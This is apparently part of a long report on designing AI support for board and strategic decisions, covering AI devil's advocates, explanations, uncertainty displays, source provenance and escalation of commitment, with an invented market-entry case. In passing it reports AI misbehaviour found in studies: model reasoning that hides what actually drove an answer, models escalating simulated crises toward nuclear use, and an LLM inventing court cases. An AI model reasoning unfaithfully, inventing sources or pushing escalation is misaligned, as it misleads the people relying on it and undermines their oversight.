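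Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four versions of a critic based on GPT-3.5. Each version challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the members' majority view, and either posted three short points at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Of the four critics, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047). If all four were useless and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would appear to make a difference.

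None of the critics significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, which is the result that matters most for a bold proposal. The improvement also came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of that data, and RiskComp was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment. The critic didn't reliably help groups notice the problem. It had RiskComp's predictions but no information about how the researchers had trained it, so a firm should at least give an AI critic the list of inputs behind a proposal.

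RiskComp was right on about 56% of the cases overall, so a critic that always opposed it argued for the wrong answer more often than the right one. Such a critic might do better against bold proposals if most of them are unsound, but it would oppose the sound ones just as strongly.

Groups with the most helpful kind of critic talked longer, and their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than members of groups without a critic did. A board that judges its meetings by members' satisfaction might therefore drop the only kind of critic that helped.

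#### Helping a group share what it knows

Córdova and colleagues found a larger effect with a newer model, GPT-5, which gave no opinion on who should get the job. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or suggest an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. With this help, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) reached the correct unanimous decision, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

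The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because groups received all three kinds of help. Groups counted as successful only if everyone agreed. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right. A board would want to know whether the AI also produced more unanimous wrong decisions. The comparison groups had no facilitator, so a competent human chair with a list of questions might do as well.

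#### Speaking for a junior colleague

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which dissent could be risky. Each of 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide the junior's bonus. The tasks were to promote a team leader and to choose a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one.

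Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In the task with AI, GPT-4o raised its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
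|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI gave counterarguments, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. A junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, also felt less isolated. But having the AI relay a junior's objections made things worse. Seniors often ignored the AI ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one), so juniors saw their own arguments dismissed without being able to defend them.

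Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment measures how people felt. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, but seniors outnumbered juniors three to one, so this doesn't prove that anyone gave in to pressure.

The result doesn't rule out anonymous objections. *conviction by proxy*, an opinion piece about facilitation, argues that an anonymous doubt differs from a staged one because somebody really holds it. The seniors in the experiment couldn't know that a person was behind the AI's message. If the company secretary reads out an objection and says that one of the directors wrote it, the others may take it more seriously. None of these experiments tested this, but it would be easy to try.

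Most of this research also used tasks unlike strategy. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI devil's advocates concentrated on questions with verifiable answers, which strategic questions rarely have.

### Should national security have a standing AI skeptic?

Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI could challenge leaders' preferred strategies and check that they have considered the main alternatives. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, is developing a similar system in its REASON programme, which would read analysts' draft reports and point out missed evidence and weak reasoning. Knack, Carter and Babuta, who studied British intelligence analysts in 2022, thought that such a system could be "a bit feisty or argumentative".

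Proposals usually go unchallenged when people most need them challenged, which is the argument for a standing skeptic. Officials in a crisis have little time to assemble a red team, but an AI can read a draft in seconds. Reviewing drafts also avoids some of the problems in the group experiments, because an analyst working alone can check a missing source before any senior person has taken a position.

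Giving the AI a permanent seat in the meeting is harder to defend. If ministers don't respect the AI, they may ignore it as the seniors did. If they respect it too much, it becomes another Kissinger, and its objection could stop a good plan. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that always showing people a second opinion reduced over-reliance on AI but increased under-reliance. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to ask a peer for a second opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in under-reliance.

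Leaving leaders to ask for criticism is a weak safeguard, because a confident group is the least likely to want it. The software that Córdova and colleagues built offers a compromise by intervening only when its assessment of the conversation passes a threshold, for instance because people agreed quickly without discussing alternatives. Counsel's *What if your devil's advocate is making things worse?* makes a similar recommendation. The company, which sells software for debates between AI models, says that a permanent contrarian lowered quality and that it now adds one only when the models agree too fast. This is a seller's account of its own product, and the debaters were AI models rather than people.

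An AI model used as a skeptic can also be biased. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that LLMs in simulated international crises tended to escalate, in some cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. A model with this tendency might produce stronger objections to a cautious plan than to an aggressive one. Before any government gives such a model a regular role, it should test the model on matched plans for restraint and for force and compare the objections.

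For now, it makes sense to have the AI produce objections before the meeting. Officials can then read them and raise the ones they believe, so that someone can answer questions about each objection and reply to a poor rebuttal. But officials may raise only the comfortable objections, so the meeting papers should also list the ones nobody raised.

### How organised dissent fails

Dissent can become a ritual in which the board appoints a critic, listens politely and approves the plan. Nemeth's research suggests that this may do harm, because rehearsing answers to a staged attack can leave people surer of their original view. The best warning sign is a long record of meetings in which nobody changed their estimate after the critic spoke. Too much criticism can also make dissent ineffective. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* describes a possible vicious circle in which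 constant challenge overloads people, who then stop wanting the critic. This is a hypothesis, but participants in the reoffending experiment did start to ignore a critic that repeated itself.

An AI critic may share the proposer's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. The stronger evidence for this concern is the research on models' shared errors. Counsel also reports that when one LLM plays both sides of a debate, the two roles share 74% of their analytical vocabulary, but this is weak evidence because people who disagree about a proposal also use many of the same words. A critic with the same model and documents as the proposer may attack the budget and the timetable but accept the claim that the leading competitor is leaving the market. Like any second opinion, the critic should therefore run on another developer's model.

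A leader can end a discussion by letting the chatbot settle it. Suppose the operations director objects that the plan needs four experienced managers from the home business, and two of them have said privately that they will retire next year. The chair types the objection into the chatbot and reads out a fluent page about recruiting managers abroad. The chatbot has no information about the two managers, but the director now has to contradict both the chair and the chatbot. As with GPT-4's replies to the BCG consultants, the length of the page is a poor guide to whether it deals with the objection.

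The board can prevent this with a rule that nobody asks an AI to respond to a colleague's objection during the meeting. If the objection raises a factual question, the objector writes the question down for the analyst to check afterwards. The objection stands until the objector withdraws it or the board settles it by vote.

Dissent can damage a person's career. Heuer feared for his promotion in the Nosenko affair, and a director who delays a plan that the chair loves may lose influence even if the delay saves the firm money. An anonymous channel helps with a first objection, but it can't protect someone who has to explain knowledge that only they have. The chair can reduce the risk by asking the person with the lowest estimate to help design the next check, and by keeping the plan's sponsor out of that person's appraisal, but no procedure removes it entirely. If a dissenter was right last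 time and lost a bonus for objecting, that will influence colleagues more than what the handbook says about dissent.

### A meeting plan for the market-entry case

The plan combines these techniques in a two-hour meeting of a chair and six directors. The sponsor is the manager who proposed entry and would run the new business. Before the meeting, the two members of the red team have spent a week on the proposal, and the chair and directors have filled in their pre-commitment sheets and revised their estimates. The AI takes no part in the meeting.

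| Minutes | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Secretary | Shows the seven probabilities without names and reads out any anonymous objections |
| 10–35 | Directors, most junior first, chair last | Each gives one fact the others may not know, then their main reason for or against |
| 35–45 | Sponsor | Answers factual questions, then leaves |
| 45–75 | Everyone | Holds a premortem on entering the market, then a shorter one on expanding at home |
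| 75–95 | Red team | Presents the best case against entry and the competitor's likely response |
| 95–105 | Everyone | Writes down a new probability, again in secret |
| 105–120 | Chair | Gives an opinion for the first time, then holds the vote |

The chair speaks last in the first round too, and then gives only a fact and a question. If facts raised in the meeting need checking, the board should postpone the vote, within the time and budget limits it has already set for checks.

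Suppose the first estimates are 60%, 60%, 55%, 50%, 50%, 45% and 30%. They average 50%, which gives an expected gain of 30 million. The operations director, who gave the 30%, reveals in the first round that two of the four managers are about to retire. After the premortem and the red team's presentation, the estimates are 50%, 45%, 45%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The average falls to 40%, and the expected gain falls to 4 million.

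The lower average estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. A premortem and a red team both look for problems, so the average may have fallen partly because the directors spent an hour hearing bad news. The two managers' retirement is a better reason to revise an estimate than the general mood, and directors should note which reason changed theirs.

Five of the seven estimates are still above the break-even point of 38.5%, so the board might approve entry by five votes to two. The two opponents then write a minority view of no more than a page, which goes into the minutes next to the decision:

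| Line | Minority view |
|---|---|
| What we would do | Expand where the firm already sells |
| Our estimate | 30% chance of success, an expected loss of 22 million |
| Main reason | The plan needs four experienced managers, and two are about to retire |
| Claim we dispute | That the firm can hire equally good managers locally within six months |
| What would show that we are wrong | Two qualified local managers sign contracts before the firm commits the main investment |

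A director from the majority has to answer the disputed claim in writing, without using an AI to draft the answer. The answer has to give facts that the opponents can check, such as "We have interviewed three candidates, and two would accept an offer", and not just say "The board considered this risk".

Recording a dissenting view doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, the State Department's analysts recorded their disagreement with the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the war went ahead. The chair should read the minority view aloud before the vote becomes final and ask each member of the majority whether it changes their estimate. If one member's estimate drops below 38.5%, the vote becomes four to three, and the board should think hard about whether to spend 100 million with a majority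 of only one.

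## Designing what the tool shows

In the market-entry case, the directors write down their own views, then read the AI's reasons and estimate before they meet. Whoever builds or buys the software decides whether the directors then see an instruction or a warning, one option or several, and a bare 70% estimate or the facts behind it. Most experiments on these choices used chess, quizzes or fact-checking, so their results apply more to how people read a display than to how a board would decide with one.

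### Recommendations and alerts

A recommendation names an action, such as "enter this market". An alert flags something important and leaves the person to decide what to do, for example "the leading competitor has stopped hiring in a market you rejected last year".

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from the business school INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, compared two kinds of AI help in chess, where software finds excellent moves and researchers can easily measure the quality of a decision. They describe the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of them with official master titles. At critical moments, players saw the best move in some games, only a warning that the moment was critical in others, and no help in the rest.

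Players who were shown the best move played better at that moment, but over the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but they also improved the moves after it. The article doesn't include figures for the later decline. Players still did better with either kind of help than without AI, so accurate recommendations helped more than they hurt.

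Poulidis and colleagues think that players put in less effort once they had the answer, and one player admitted to getting lazy. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program's best move is best only if the right moves follow it, and a human player may not find them. This could also explain the decline. A lazy player needs a reason to think, but a player who can't handle the resulting position needs the tool to suggest an easier move.

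Strategic advice can have the same weakness. Suppose the AI's 70% estimate assumes that the firm hires good managers for the new market. Suppose also that the firm has only a 60% chance of doing so, and that the venture's chance of success is 30% if it doesn't:

```
chance of success = 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 54%

expected gain     = 0.54 × 260 − 100 ≈ 40 million
```

Entry is still worthwhile, but its expected gain is only about half of the original 82 million. An easier plan with an expected gain of 50 million would now be better, although an AI that assumed perfect execution would rank that plan second. A recommendation should therefore list the later steps assumed in its estimate.

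#### A button that reveals the answer

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a later 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. Every student got alerts, and one randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move. Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who had it. Those with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the difference may come from less practice. They pressed the button more often over time, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

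Sinchaisri models a similar trade-off between the immediate gains from precise advice and the skill people need when advice is missing or wrong. Most research may understate the value of learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis that found people and AI together did no better, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. They think this result is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn.

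A firm that enters a market faces years of further decisions there, and its directors will make those decisions better if they understand why they chose the plan. The simplest lesson from the chess students is that the software should release its recommendation only once every director has handed in a pre-commitment sheet, rather than on demand.

Alerts suit experienced people who have time to think. In the first chess experiment, alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of recommendations, but helped weaker players less. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft has no time to think and needs an instruction instead.

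Strategic alerts will also be less accurate than the ones in chess, where the program could calculate that a strong move existed. Nobody can calculate whether one exists in a market, so some alerts will be false alarms, and managers who see too many of these will stop reading the alerts. Each alert should at least show the fact that triggered it, so that someone who knows the market can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

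### One answer or evidence about several

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which decision support helps people test their own ideas instead of making recommendations. The person names the possible answers, and the tool provides evidence for and against each one. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach as an alternative to cognitive forcing. With evaluative AI, there may be no recommendation to hold back.

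In a 2024 study by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people judged house prices with an AI's help. Those who saw evidence for and against each possible answer decided more accurately than those who saw a recommendation, and relied on the AI less. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

The software in that experiment calculated from data how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price. A strategic tool lacks such calculated weights. An LLM can write five fluent points for or against any option, and a page with five points on each side makes the sides look equally strong, even though one point may outweigh the other nine.

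A builder can reduce this problem by ranking the points by how much each one changes the estimate. In the market-entry case, the page could show a bar for each of the four inputs, with its length showing how far the estimated chance of success falls if that input is false. The competitor's departure would get a bar of 45 percentage points and the licence one of only 10, so a director would probably spend less time on the licence. Because the lengths come from the AI's own estimates, they can show what its advice depends on but not whether the advice is right.

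If an evaluative AI tool assesses only the options that directors think of, it will also never propose a bold option of its own, like Move 37. It can instead add the option it ranks highest to the directors' list without marking which one that is. The directors would then write down an estimate for every option before reading the evidence.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a compromise in which the tool explains only its top answer when its confidence is high, and also explains the alternatives when it falls below a threshold. This saves reading time but requires a reliable measure of confidence, which is harder to obtain from LLMs than from earlier predictive models. For a strategic proposal, the tool should always show alternatives, because an overconfident model would omit them when they matter most.

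### When explanations help

Many experiments have found that people don't judge advice better when they know the reasons for it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI depends on how much work they save. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and an explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem gives them no more reason to check. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong answer easier to spot, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

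No explanation can make a market entry as easy to check as a route through a maze. But it can make one fact easy to check. Compare two explanations that an AI might give for the same recommendation:

| Explanation | What a director can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The market is attractive because competition is weakening and demand is strong." | Agree or disagree |
| "Entry loses money on average if the leading competitor stays. The evidence that it is leaving is one trade-press article and a fall in job adverts. Its suppliers would know whether it has ordered for next year." | Ask two suppliers |

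The first explanation is more impressive, so a sponsor might well prefer it. To test whether directors respond to an explanation's content, a buyer can borrow a design from *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). The study gave learners recommended chess moves with no explanation, a useful explanation, or a placebo, which had the form of an explanation but no useful content. If directors accept a recommendation as readily with a placebo as with real reasons, the content of the explanations isn't affecting their decisions.

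#### The fact-checking experiment

Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI's help. Each person saw the AI's verdict (true or false), a certainty score and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the certainty score, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, or chose to do more research.

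| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so neither explanation clearly changed reliance on wrong verdicts. Explanations did make people less likely to open the documents, which saves time if the explanation summarizes them accurately but is dangerous if it doesn't. Some participants, however, said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

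Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI's output well. But every group had that access, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without penalty, and they would probably have accepted more wrong verdicts if they'd had to decide immediately.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. The correlations were small, but they suggest that the directors who most need to check the sources may be the least likely to open them. The tool should therefore show the evidence for the deciding assumption on the page, without requiring a click.

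#### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

An LLM writes an explanation like any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, so the explanation may not describe the calculation behind the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how understandable it seems), faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's actual processing) and utility (how much it helps the user). Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation itself, but they need a test to judge faithfulness.

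In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs example questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step reasoning contained other justifications for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern, so anyone who read only the reasoning would not have known what had influenced the answer.

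A strategic tool could do the same with a preference for fashionable strategies or for whatever the prompt's author seemed to want. An analyst can check for this by removing a stated reason and running the question again. If the AI attributes its advice to growing demand but gives the same advice when demand is flat, growth was not decisive. But the advice may have stayed the same because another reason was enough to support it, so the analyst should also remove reasons in pairs.

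An explanation can be faithful to how a model works without being useful to the reader. The certainty explanations in the fact-checking experiment came from a method that finds the passages with the most influence on the model's certainty. One claim was that windmills never generate as much energy as it took to build them. A headline contradicted this claim and raised the model's certainty that it was false, but part of the same headline repeated words from the claim and lowered that certainty. This may well describe how the model processed the text, but it's little help to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true. One participant called some of these explanations "very contradictory".

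### Numbers, ranges and words

People respond to an AI's certainty score even when it doesn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI's high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as its low-certainty ones. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with certainty above 50%, compared with 47% of those below.

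A score also needs a label that explains what it measures. Participants saw that the AI had judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty". Many readers would take this to mean a 31% chance that the claim is false, in which case the AI should have said "true". But the score came from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. On one common scale, an entropy-based certainty of 31% corresponds to a probability of about 82% that the claim is false.

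People can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In a 1951 estimate, American intelligence officials called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A tool that uses words such as "likely" should print the matching percentages beside them.

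A range shows uncertainty better than a single figure, but LLMs' ranges tend to be too narrow, as the tests of 2026 models showed. The tool can address this by showing the AI's forecasting record next to its estimate.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that numerical ranges lowered people's trust in published figures only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it more. This offers some reassurance to builders who worry that a range will make users distrust the tool, although the figures were facts such as unemployment rates, not strategic forecasts. It might also be good for users to distrust a strategic forecast that is poor.

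#### "I'm not sure"

First-person hedges change how people use an AI's answers. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

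Starting every answer with "I'm not sure" would probably help for a few weeks, until users learned to skip the phrase. A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which the firm can check against the AI's forecasting record. "I'm not sure" also gives a board nothing to investigate, whereas a director can act on a similar doubt stated specifically, such as "I found no evidence after March that the competitor is leaving".

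### Showing where each claim came from

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from: its source, author and date. Many AI tools already provide links, but in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Convenience plausibly explains much of the gap, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

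Links can reassure people who never open them. In one of the earlier studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, though most didn't click. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' reputations partly explain this effect. The researchers in that study had picked reliable sources, but a strategic tool may cite a supplier's brochure or a document that doesn't exist. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes how lawyers filed a court brief with six cases invented by an LLM.

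The software should copy the passage cited for each claim from the stored document instead of having the LLM retype it. This prevents invented quotations, although someone still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the claim. If a claim has no matching passage, the software should mark it as the AI's own inference.

Readers also need to know who wrote the evidence. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained, and some tried to guess the source from the format and language. Some found documents with statistics more believable, though statistics alone don't show that a source is good. In a boardroom, this habit would favour an industry association that reports growth of "12% a year" over a former manager who thinks the market is shrinking.

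For each important claim, the tool can show the source passage, its author and date, who paid for the work, and which other claims depend on the same source. Shared sources are easy to overlook because two footnotes can make one company's claim look like two pieces of evidence.

### A one-page display for the market-entry case

The sketch below shows what the directors could see after they have written down their own estimates. As before, the details are invented.

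| Part of the page | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Question | Enter the new market, expand at home, or wait? |
| Range | 70% chance of success if all four inputs are right; 25% if the leading competitor stays. Break-even is 38.5%. The firm would gain 160 million or lose 100 million. |
| AI's record | Events it gave a 70% chance happened 45% of the time (20 forecasts) |
| Deciding assumption | The leading competitor is leaving. Not yet confirmed outside the system. |
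| Later steps assumed | Sign a distributor; move four experienced managers from the home business |
| Sources | Competitor: trade press, 3 September 2026, and its own job adverts, 14 September 2026. Capacity: distributor's website, undated. Growth: industry association, 2025, possibly using the distributor's figures. Licence: regulator's website, 2024. |
| Strongest case against | Two foreign firms failed here. If the competitor stays, it can cut prices until the firm gives up. |
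| What is missing | Interviews with customers; the reasons for the two failures; whether the four managers would go |
| Response | Enter / run a trial shipment / expand at home / not enough information. Nothing is selected in advance. |

The page has no headline recommendation, because the directors have already seen the option and need reasons to judge it. The tool keeps the AI's full argument on a second page for anyone who wants it. A person or another developer's model should write the case against the option, as with any critique.

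None of the items has been shown to improve strategic decisions, and the evidence for some is much more remote than for others:

| Item | What it is for | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Range and record | To stop a single confident figure from settling the matter | People responded to a certainty score in fact-checking |
| Deciding assumption | To direct checking to the fact that could reverse the decision | Easier checking reduced over-reliance in the maze studies |
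| Later steps | To show what the firm would have to do well | Chess players did worse after the recommended move |
| Sources and dates | To expose old, biased or duplicated evidence | People opened documents shown on the same screen |
| Case against | To give the board more than the sponsor's arguments | Evidence for and against improved judgements of house prices |
| What is missing | To prompt directors to add what they know | Research on omissions by AI models |
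| No pre-selected response | To avoid making approval the easiest choice | Experiments on defaults in other fields |

There is strong evidence from other settings that defaults affect choices. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments in 2019 and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was preselected. A vote on 100 million differs from a pension form, and few directors would enter a market just because that option was preselected. But an "accept" button that is larger than the others, or the only one that doesn't require a reason, makes approval slightly easier without benefiting the firm. In the film-question experiments, people with AI advice rarely admitted that they didn't know, so the tool needs a separate "not enough information" button.

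The list of what is missing is the hardest item to produce. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how models given a narrow instruction leave out safety-critical signals that they could otherwise report. An open instruction can bring those signals back. The paper compares a prompt to the image in the mind of someone searching a crowded scene, who finds the target and overlooks everything else.

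If an analyst asks an AI only about the size of a market, the AI may therefore ignore a lawsuit described in the same documents. The analyst can give the documents to the AI again in a new session and ask what in them could affect the decision, without mentioning market size. This recovers only facts in the documents, and nobody had written down that two of the four managers were about to retire. The operations director knew, however, and seeing "whether the four managers would go" on the page would give the director an obvious reason to speak up.

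### Too much transparency

Even if each of these items is useful, showing all the evidence for all of them can give people more than they can process. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem, known as information overload. More information improves decisions up to a point, then makes them worse. Beyond that point, people struggle to set priorities and to remember what they read earlier. The review also links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance, so forty pages of reasons may produce more agreement and less scrutiny.

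Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or an LLM chatbot for three tasks, each requiring more information than the last. The chatbot made the work feel easier overall, and people finished the simpler tasks faster with it. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. Participants didn't prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

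A page stays in view, so a director can compare the deciding assumption with its source, whereas a chat answer scrolls away. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two formats. For a board, this could mean one fixed page that everyone reads and a chat window where directors can ask factual questions before the meeting but not during it.

A workable rule is for the builder to put a fact on the first page if it could reverse the decision, alone or together with other facts from the same source, and to put the rest on later pages. In the market-entry display, the licence would normally move to a later page, while the growth figure would stay on the first if the distributor supplied it.

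Any limit on length gives power to whoever applies it. A sponsor who edits the first page can move the two failed entrants to page 14 and still say truthfully that the board received everything. So the analyst, who doesn't report to the sponsor, should decide what appears on the first page. One of the sponsor's opponents should read the later pages and have the right to move one item to the first page.

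## Keeping the decision open to revision

A well-designed page can't protect a board that doesn't notice it trusts the AI too much, and directors may feel just as sure of bad advice as of good advice. Pre-commitment sheets, source checks and premortems all come before the vote. If an error gets past them, the firm still spends the 100 million.

Revisability is how far an organisation can change or stop a decision later at acceptable cost. It limits the damage from errors that nobody has found. A firm that rents a warehouse for a year loses less from a bad forecast than one that builds one, whatever its directors believed when they voted. But the option to stop helps only if the firm uses it, and people often continue with plans that are going badly.

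### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In the best-known experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), participants played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million in research money, while others were told that a predecessor had made the choice. All then learned how the chosen division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. Participants gave that division the most when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

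Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result.

The evidence on sunk costs, or money already spent that can't be recovered, is firmer. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results. Sunk costs made people more willing to continue a project by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the results varied widely. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, which is a concern for a venture that takes six years to succeed. Familiarity with economic decision-making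 didn't clearly reduce the effect, but only three samples consisted of non-students with that familiarity, so the size of the effect among directors is uncertain.

People also persist with projects for reasons other than money. strategy+business lists beliefs that can keep a doomed project alive, including that stopping would harm someone's career and that breaking a public commitment would look bad. A chief executive who has told investors that the firm will enter a market must later explain any withdrawal to them.

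AI tools may also add momentum to a proposal, though this is a plausible risk and not an experimental finding. A system that recommends entering a market can also draft the distributor's contract, the job adverts and the press release before the board has met. A military planning tool can do the same with movement and fuel orders. These drafts take little effort to produce, but someone may send the contract early to save time, and the distributor may start hiring. If the board then votes against entry, it lets down a partner that has already acted on the plan.

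#### Do AI advisers escalate too?

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. After bad results, the model gave only $4.65 million of the $20 million to the division it had originally chosen. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

Two changes to the set-up reversed this. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. In another version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave the division 69% of the money on average. That version is weaker evidence of a bias because the executive owned stock options tied to the division, which created a selfish reason to fund it.

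Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which LLMs recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the better expected value. An analyst who asks an AI whether to continue should therefore leave out the money already spent and the names of the plan's supporters, since neither affects the return on further spending.

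### What helps people stop

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Stopping rules that the executives had set for themselves at launch did little, and neither did better information. The most effective remedy was having a new person make the later decision, followed closely by having the executives commit to a stopping rule that someone else had written. Neither completely removed the bias toward keeping the product.

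Self-set limits may still be worth trying, because *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that minimum targets reduced escalation. The experiment also found support for making failure less threatening and for judging managers on how they decided instead of on the outcome. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the test of judging the process as closely as they could and didn't find the original effect.

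Even a rule set from outside can backfire when the result narrowly misses it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a new car part. Some of them learned that its market share had to be at least 25%. After two years the share was 23.75% and falling. Students who knew the rule rated this performance as less bad than the others did (4.17 against 5.03 on a nine-point scale) and were more likely to continue the product. They seem to have judged the product against the 25% minimum, which was easier than its original target and looked within reach. The rule had this effect even on students who hadn't launched the product.

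Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, got a surprising result from 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm. The employees imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 on winning a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk another $40,000 on a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000, a bet that loses $20,000 on average. This is how many continued:

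| Who made the first decision | Told it showed good judgement | Told it showed poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Replacing the decision-maker made little difference overall (50% of those responsible continued, compared with 45% of the replacements). The people responsible were much more likely to persist after kind feedback, which seems to contradict Simonson and Staw's advice to make failure less threatening. But the wording of the two options changed along with the feedback, so the praise may not explain the difference. If praise is the cause, a chair could promise that stopping won't harm the sponsor's career without saying the plan was good.

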